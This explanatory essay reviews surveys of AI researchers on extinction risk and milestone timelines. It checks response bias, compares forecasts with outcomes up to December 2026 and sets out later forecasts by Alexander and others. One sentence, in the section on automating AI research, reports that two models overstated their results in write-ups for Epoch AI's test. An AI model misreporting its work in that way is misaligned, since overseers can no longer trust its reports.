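Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people can have quit in protest at the extinction questions. Her best evidence is that the median for extinction or permanent disempowerment was also 5% among people who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts for AI safety cannot be producing the result. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were less likely to respond, as Mitchell suspected, but 59% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents.

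The results could still be biased the other way by people who, like Dietterich, stay away because they reject the premise. Grace guessed, from an informal poll with twelve answers, that about a tenth of non-respondents might have declined because of their opinions. Suppose all of these objectors put the risk at zero and the other non-respondents think like the respondents. Since 85% of those invited did not answer, objectors would make up 8.5% of those invited. About 47% of everyone invited would then put the risk below 5%, and the median would still be 5%. Grace's conclusion therefore holds on her own estimate, but narrowly, since the median would drop below 5% if objectors made up more than about 13.5% of those invited.

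If Grace is right that people who have barely considered the subject give the same 5% as everyone else, the figure is probably free of activist bias, but it is hard to call it an expert judgment. It is still good evidence against the idea that AI researchers are confident that AI will be safe, which is one of the uses she claims for it.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) criticized Grace's surveys for treating researchers as people with special knowledge of the future. In the summer of 2024, the team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. Of all respondents, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

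These results don't contradict a median of 5%, since a person can put extinction at 5% and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. The team sorted the answers into about 50 categories, so no single worry got more than 11%. Alignment and control got 4% as a separate category, and disempowerment, advanced AI and unspecified safety fears got another 5% between them. Together with existential risk, these categories total at most 12%, since one answer could fall into several. AI Impacts had found a similar order of concerns in 2023, when 86% of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh of eleven scenarios.

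The London survey is no less vulnerable to response bias than Grace's 2023 survey. The team invited 99,516 people and analyzed 4,260 responses, or 4.3%, while Grace's survey had a 15% response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% because they count everyone who started. The London survey's main contribution is to show that very few researchers put extinction first without being prompted. Alexander had similarly written that few of the 2016 respondents saw an emergency.

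### From opinion to action

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories did not pause. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent researchers signed both, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the second.

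Most surveyed researchers did not favor slowing AI progress. When AI Impacts asked them in October 2023 which pace would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower one, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. A larger share, 70%, wanted society to do more safety research, but wanting this commits a researcher to much less than wanting a slowdown, since somebody else can do the research. Only 10% said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, which Katja Grace treats as a rough upper limit on the share who work on existential safety.

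By 2026, some current and former employees of AI labs put the risk much higher than the survey medians. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of their estimates. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people chose to speak, and Hubinger's job is to reduce the danger, so their estimates are weak evidence of what the average researcher thinks. Hubinger does act on the argument he accepts, though critics would add that Anthropic is also building the technology.

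The condition in Williams's estimate implies that regulation or a coordinated slowdown would reduce the danger. Nobody who sees such a risk within three or ten years can say that it is too early to work on the problem, which is the reason Alexander charitably offered for researchers in 2016.

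## Which forecasts came true

Alexander picked out a few forecasts to show how widely they ranged. The researchers expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds within three years and to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker within four. They thought AI was ten years away from writing a high-school history essay, 12 from controlling a robot that could outrun the fastest people over 5 kilometers, nearly 50 from doing original mathematical research, and 80 from doing AI research.

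Alexander also gave 26 years for writing a New York Times bestseller, but Grace and colleagues reported 33 years, or 2049. They reported 43 years, or about 2059, for mathematical research. The 80 years for AI research is at the low end of their results, which were 80 years among researchers who had studied in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America.

### Why AI research came last

After teasing the researchers for predicting that their own job would be automated last, Alexander offered a kinder explanation. People think vaguely about jobs they don't do. An AI researcher may suppose that a novelist only has to be good with words, but knows from daily experience how many different things AI research involves and how hard each would be to automate.

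Grace had a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. The survey team had asked about "AI researcher" as an occupation but about mathematical research as a narrow task, and a whole occupation should take longer to automate than a task with a similar name. She warned that the dates did not show that AI research was harder than mathematics.

The 2023 survey supports her. In it, Grace and colleagues added a narrow version of AI research: carrying out a machine learning study and writing a paper good enough for a leading conference. Respondents forecast that AI would manage this in 19 years, slightly sooner than the 22 years they gave for publishable mathematical theorems. If researchers saw difficulty only in work they knew, they should have expected the machine learning paper to come later than the theorems.

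But her point can't explain why the forecast for AI researcher was so much later than the one for surgeon, which is also an occupation and which the 2016 respondents put 31 to 46 years away. Alexander's explanation may still be right for that gap. The late dates are also unreliable. Respondents who had studied in Asia forecast 109 years for AI researcher and 104 for all occupations, which can't both be right if AI research is an occupation.

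Recent evidence on automating AI research is mixed. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described a harder test, in which two models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated their results. AI is still well short of doing the whole job better and more cheaply than people, but a forecast of 2096 or later is hard to defend after the change Anthropic estimated over six months.

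### Alexander's own check

In his 2023 essay for the magazine Asterisk, Alexander checked all 32 milestones, with judges helping him decide which ones AI had reached. He counted six that came earlier than the 2016 respondents had predicted and six that came later or were overdue. By the dates in his table, however, eight were late, three of them by a year or less. Poker and the school essay arrived in the predicted year. Only Angry Birds fell outside the respondents' 90% range, because they had been 90% sure that AI would have won by then. Alexander was amazed by the forecasts' accuracy.

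How accurate the forecasts look depends partly on the kind of average used. Alexander used the median answers, which predicted that AI would write a school essay by 2023, while the averaged curves in the 2017 paper put it in 2026. Measured against those curves, the surveyed researchers were more often too cautious than too hopeful. At least nine of the eleven milestones Alexander counted as reached came early, some by just a few months, and only four others were overdue.

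The 2022 panel did much worse. Alexander now counted nine milestones as reached, and all nine had come earlier than the panel predicted. (He left out two that he had counted for 2016, transcribing speech and making a video from a new angle.) The panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Some had happened before the survey. The program Pluribus, for example, had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the panel expected this milestone in 2027. Grace had kept such questions so the survey would match the one from 2016.

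Respondents might have assumed they had misunderstood a question about something AI could already do. Alexander answered this objection by pointing to ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey ended and met five more milestones that the panel had expected to take between four and ten years. Still, the nine misses are not all independent, because one product accounts for five of them.

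The panel was also poor at predicting which tasks would come first. The correlation between the predicted and actual orders was 0.1 to 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. At 0.2, one order accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other.

Alexander suspected that people answer such questions by choosing a number of years that sounds reasonable. Platt's Law, an old joke about AI forecasts, is that human-level AI is always about 30 years away. Alexander tested his suspicion by comparing the dates researchers gave in 2016 and 2022. If they had a particular year in mind and had learned nothing new, their dates should have stayed the same, but if they were only choosing a number of years, their dates should have moved six years later. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two predictions.

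However, a date can slip for good reasons. Suppose a milestone has the same chance *h* of arriving each year. The number of years *m* until it is 50% likely to have arrived satisfies

(1 − h)ᵐ = 1/2

If the milestone has a 10% chance of arriving each year, *m* is about 6.6 years. If it still hasn't arrived six years later, *m* is still about 6.6 years, so a careful forecaster should move the date back by the full six years. The slip alone therefore doesn't show that researchers were careless. The poker answer is better evidence of carelessness.

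Between the two surveys, three forecasts moved far in the other direction. The median date moved 29 years earlier for mathematical research, 24 years earlier for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition, and 14 years earlier for writing a bestseller. The 2022 panel expected the Putnam milestone by 2027, so on mathematics it was much closer to the truth than the researchers whose accuracy had amazed Alexander.

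### The milestones up to December 2026

The largest forecasting errors since then have been in mathematics. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

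The 2016 milestone for mathematical research requires a machine to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself. A strict judge could object that people had posed the open problems. The Putnam milestone is easier to judge, since its problems have known solutions and are meant for undergraduates. Systems that can settle research problems of this difficulty should be able to match the best entrants.

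Robots have also made visible progress, but it is harder to compare with the forecast. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*, describe 400-meter races between robots in Beijing in August 2026. The winner of the obstacle race took 4 minutes and 11 seconds. The survey's forecast was about a 5-kilometer race against the fastest people, so these results are little help in judging it.

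The forecast years below come from the averaged curves in the 2017 paper. An asterisk marks a milestone whose wording leaves room for dispute.

| Milestone | Forecast | What happened | Source for outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds* | 2019 | Not reached by June 2023 | Alexander | Forecast too early |
| World Series of Poker | 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals in 2019 | Alexander | About right |
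| Folding laundry* | 2022 | Not reached by June 2023 | Alexander | Forecast too early |
| School history essay | 2026 | Reached by 2023 | Alexander | Forecast too late |
| Top 40 song* | 2027 | Not reached by June 2023 | Alexander | Not yet due |
| Truck driving* | 2027 | Forecast year still ahead | Grace and colleagues (forecast only) | Not yet due |
| 5-kilometer race | 2028 | Robots raced each other over 400 meters, August 2026 | Zhang and Chen | Not yet due |
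| Bestseller* | 2049 | Not reached by June 2023 | Alexander | Not yet due |
| Putnam competition | 2050 | Harder problems solved by September 2026 | Todd | Forecast too late |
| Mathematical research* | 2059 | Hundreds of open problems solved by October 2026 | Todd | Forecast too late, on most readings |

The song and the book only have to be "good enough" to reach the charts or the bestseller list. Sales also depend on publicity and the name on the cover, so a failure to sell would not settle the question. The truck-driving forecast covers the whole occupation, so a truck that drives itself on the highway but needs a person for the rest of the job would not fulfill it.

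The forecasts for Angry Birds and laundry have a different problem. The 2023 survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could manage it within a year, whether or not any lab chose to try. Alexander checked what AI had actually done. A lab with a large budget might have beaten the best Angry Birds players years ago if it had tried. Folding laundry is a better test because a machine that worked as well and as fast as an ordinary shop employee would be worth money, so labs have a reason to build one.

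Respondents gave 20 milestones at least an even chance of happening by mid-2026, so on average at least ten should have happened by then. By Alexander's count for the 2016 survey, AI had reached nine of them by June 2023, three years before that date. The short-range forecasts were reasonable, though perhaps slightly too late. The long-range forecasts for mathematics were wrong by more than two decades.

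### The 10% chance of HLMI by 2025

HLMI did not arrive by 2025, but this is only weak evidence against the 2016 forecast of a 10% chance. Suppose someone had trusted that forecast and a forecast of 1% equally. The two forecasts implied 90% and 99% chances that HLMI would not arrive by 2025, so trust in the 2016 forecast should fall only from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.99), or about 48%.

A respondent who was nearly certain that HLMI would arrive by 2025 was wrong. Forecasts that give an event about a 10% chance are better tested as a group, by checking whether about one in ten comes true. The 2022 panel failed this test because it gave eight milestones, a quarter of the list, less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did.

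Respondents to the later surveys still thought HLMI could arrive early. Grace and colleagues reported a forecast of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029 in the 2022 survey and by 2027 in the 2023 survey. The wait for a 10% chance fell from nine years in the original survey to seven and then to four.

### How more recent forecasters did

Todd, who writes about AI and had made forecasts of his own, compared predictions from the previous 18 months with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb was that whatever they promised in six months took six to 18 months.

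Todd had been more bullish than most, but he still underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. He had also given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize ones by December 2027. He says he went wrong because he assumed that the faster progress since 2024 might not last, and because he didn't appreciate that on a steady trend a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

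His conclusion that almost everyone underestimated the speed of AI progress is right for mathematics and coding, but these errors are closely related, because a single burst of progress raises scores on many tests at once. A forecaster who fails to predict the burst will be wrong on all of them. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

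Forecasts over a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI compared predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The median prediction for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. For simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low.

Some forecasters predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. In July 2026 they raised the 65% figure to 75%. Todd still considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

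### Alexander's later dates

In 2023 Alexander concluded that AI able to do anything people can do would probably arrive in 10 to 40 years. He had compared Grace's surveys with two other methods. On Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate predictions, the expected date had moved by 15 years in three years. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of the charity Open Philanthropy had estimated that training an AI with as much computing power as a human brain would become affordable in 2052. Two years later she moved the date to 2040.

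Alexander admitted that none of these forecasts was very good, but he thought it would be worse to say only that nobody knows. People who hear that tend to decide that AI must be very near or very far away. If forecasters are unreliable, the true date could be earlier or later than they think.

By June 2026 he had given more exact figures in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blog that followed Slate Star Codex. He gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He thought 2031 was the most likely single year. He assumed no catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, and no international pause in AI research. He mostly deferred to the group behind *AI 2027*, to which he had contributed, but preferred Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's.

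The middle date is close to the early end of his 2023 range, partly because the target is easier, leaving out physical work and a tenth of knowledge work jobs. He expected AI to take longer to become clearly smarter than the greatest human experts in 90% of fields, with an even chance that this would take less than four more years.

He also separated what AI can do from what employers will use it for, a distinction that some of Grace's respondents may have missed. He gave an even chance that such AI would be doing half of all knowledge work jobs less than ten years after it arrived. This part of the forecast may be the least reliable, because Alexander expects regulation to be the main cause of any long delay, and Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with good records on AI's technical progress have done much worse on politics and culture.
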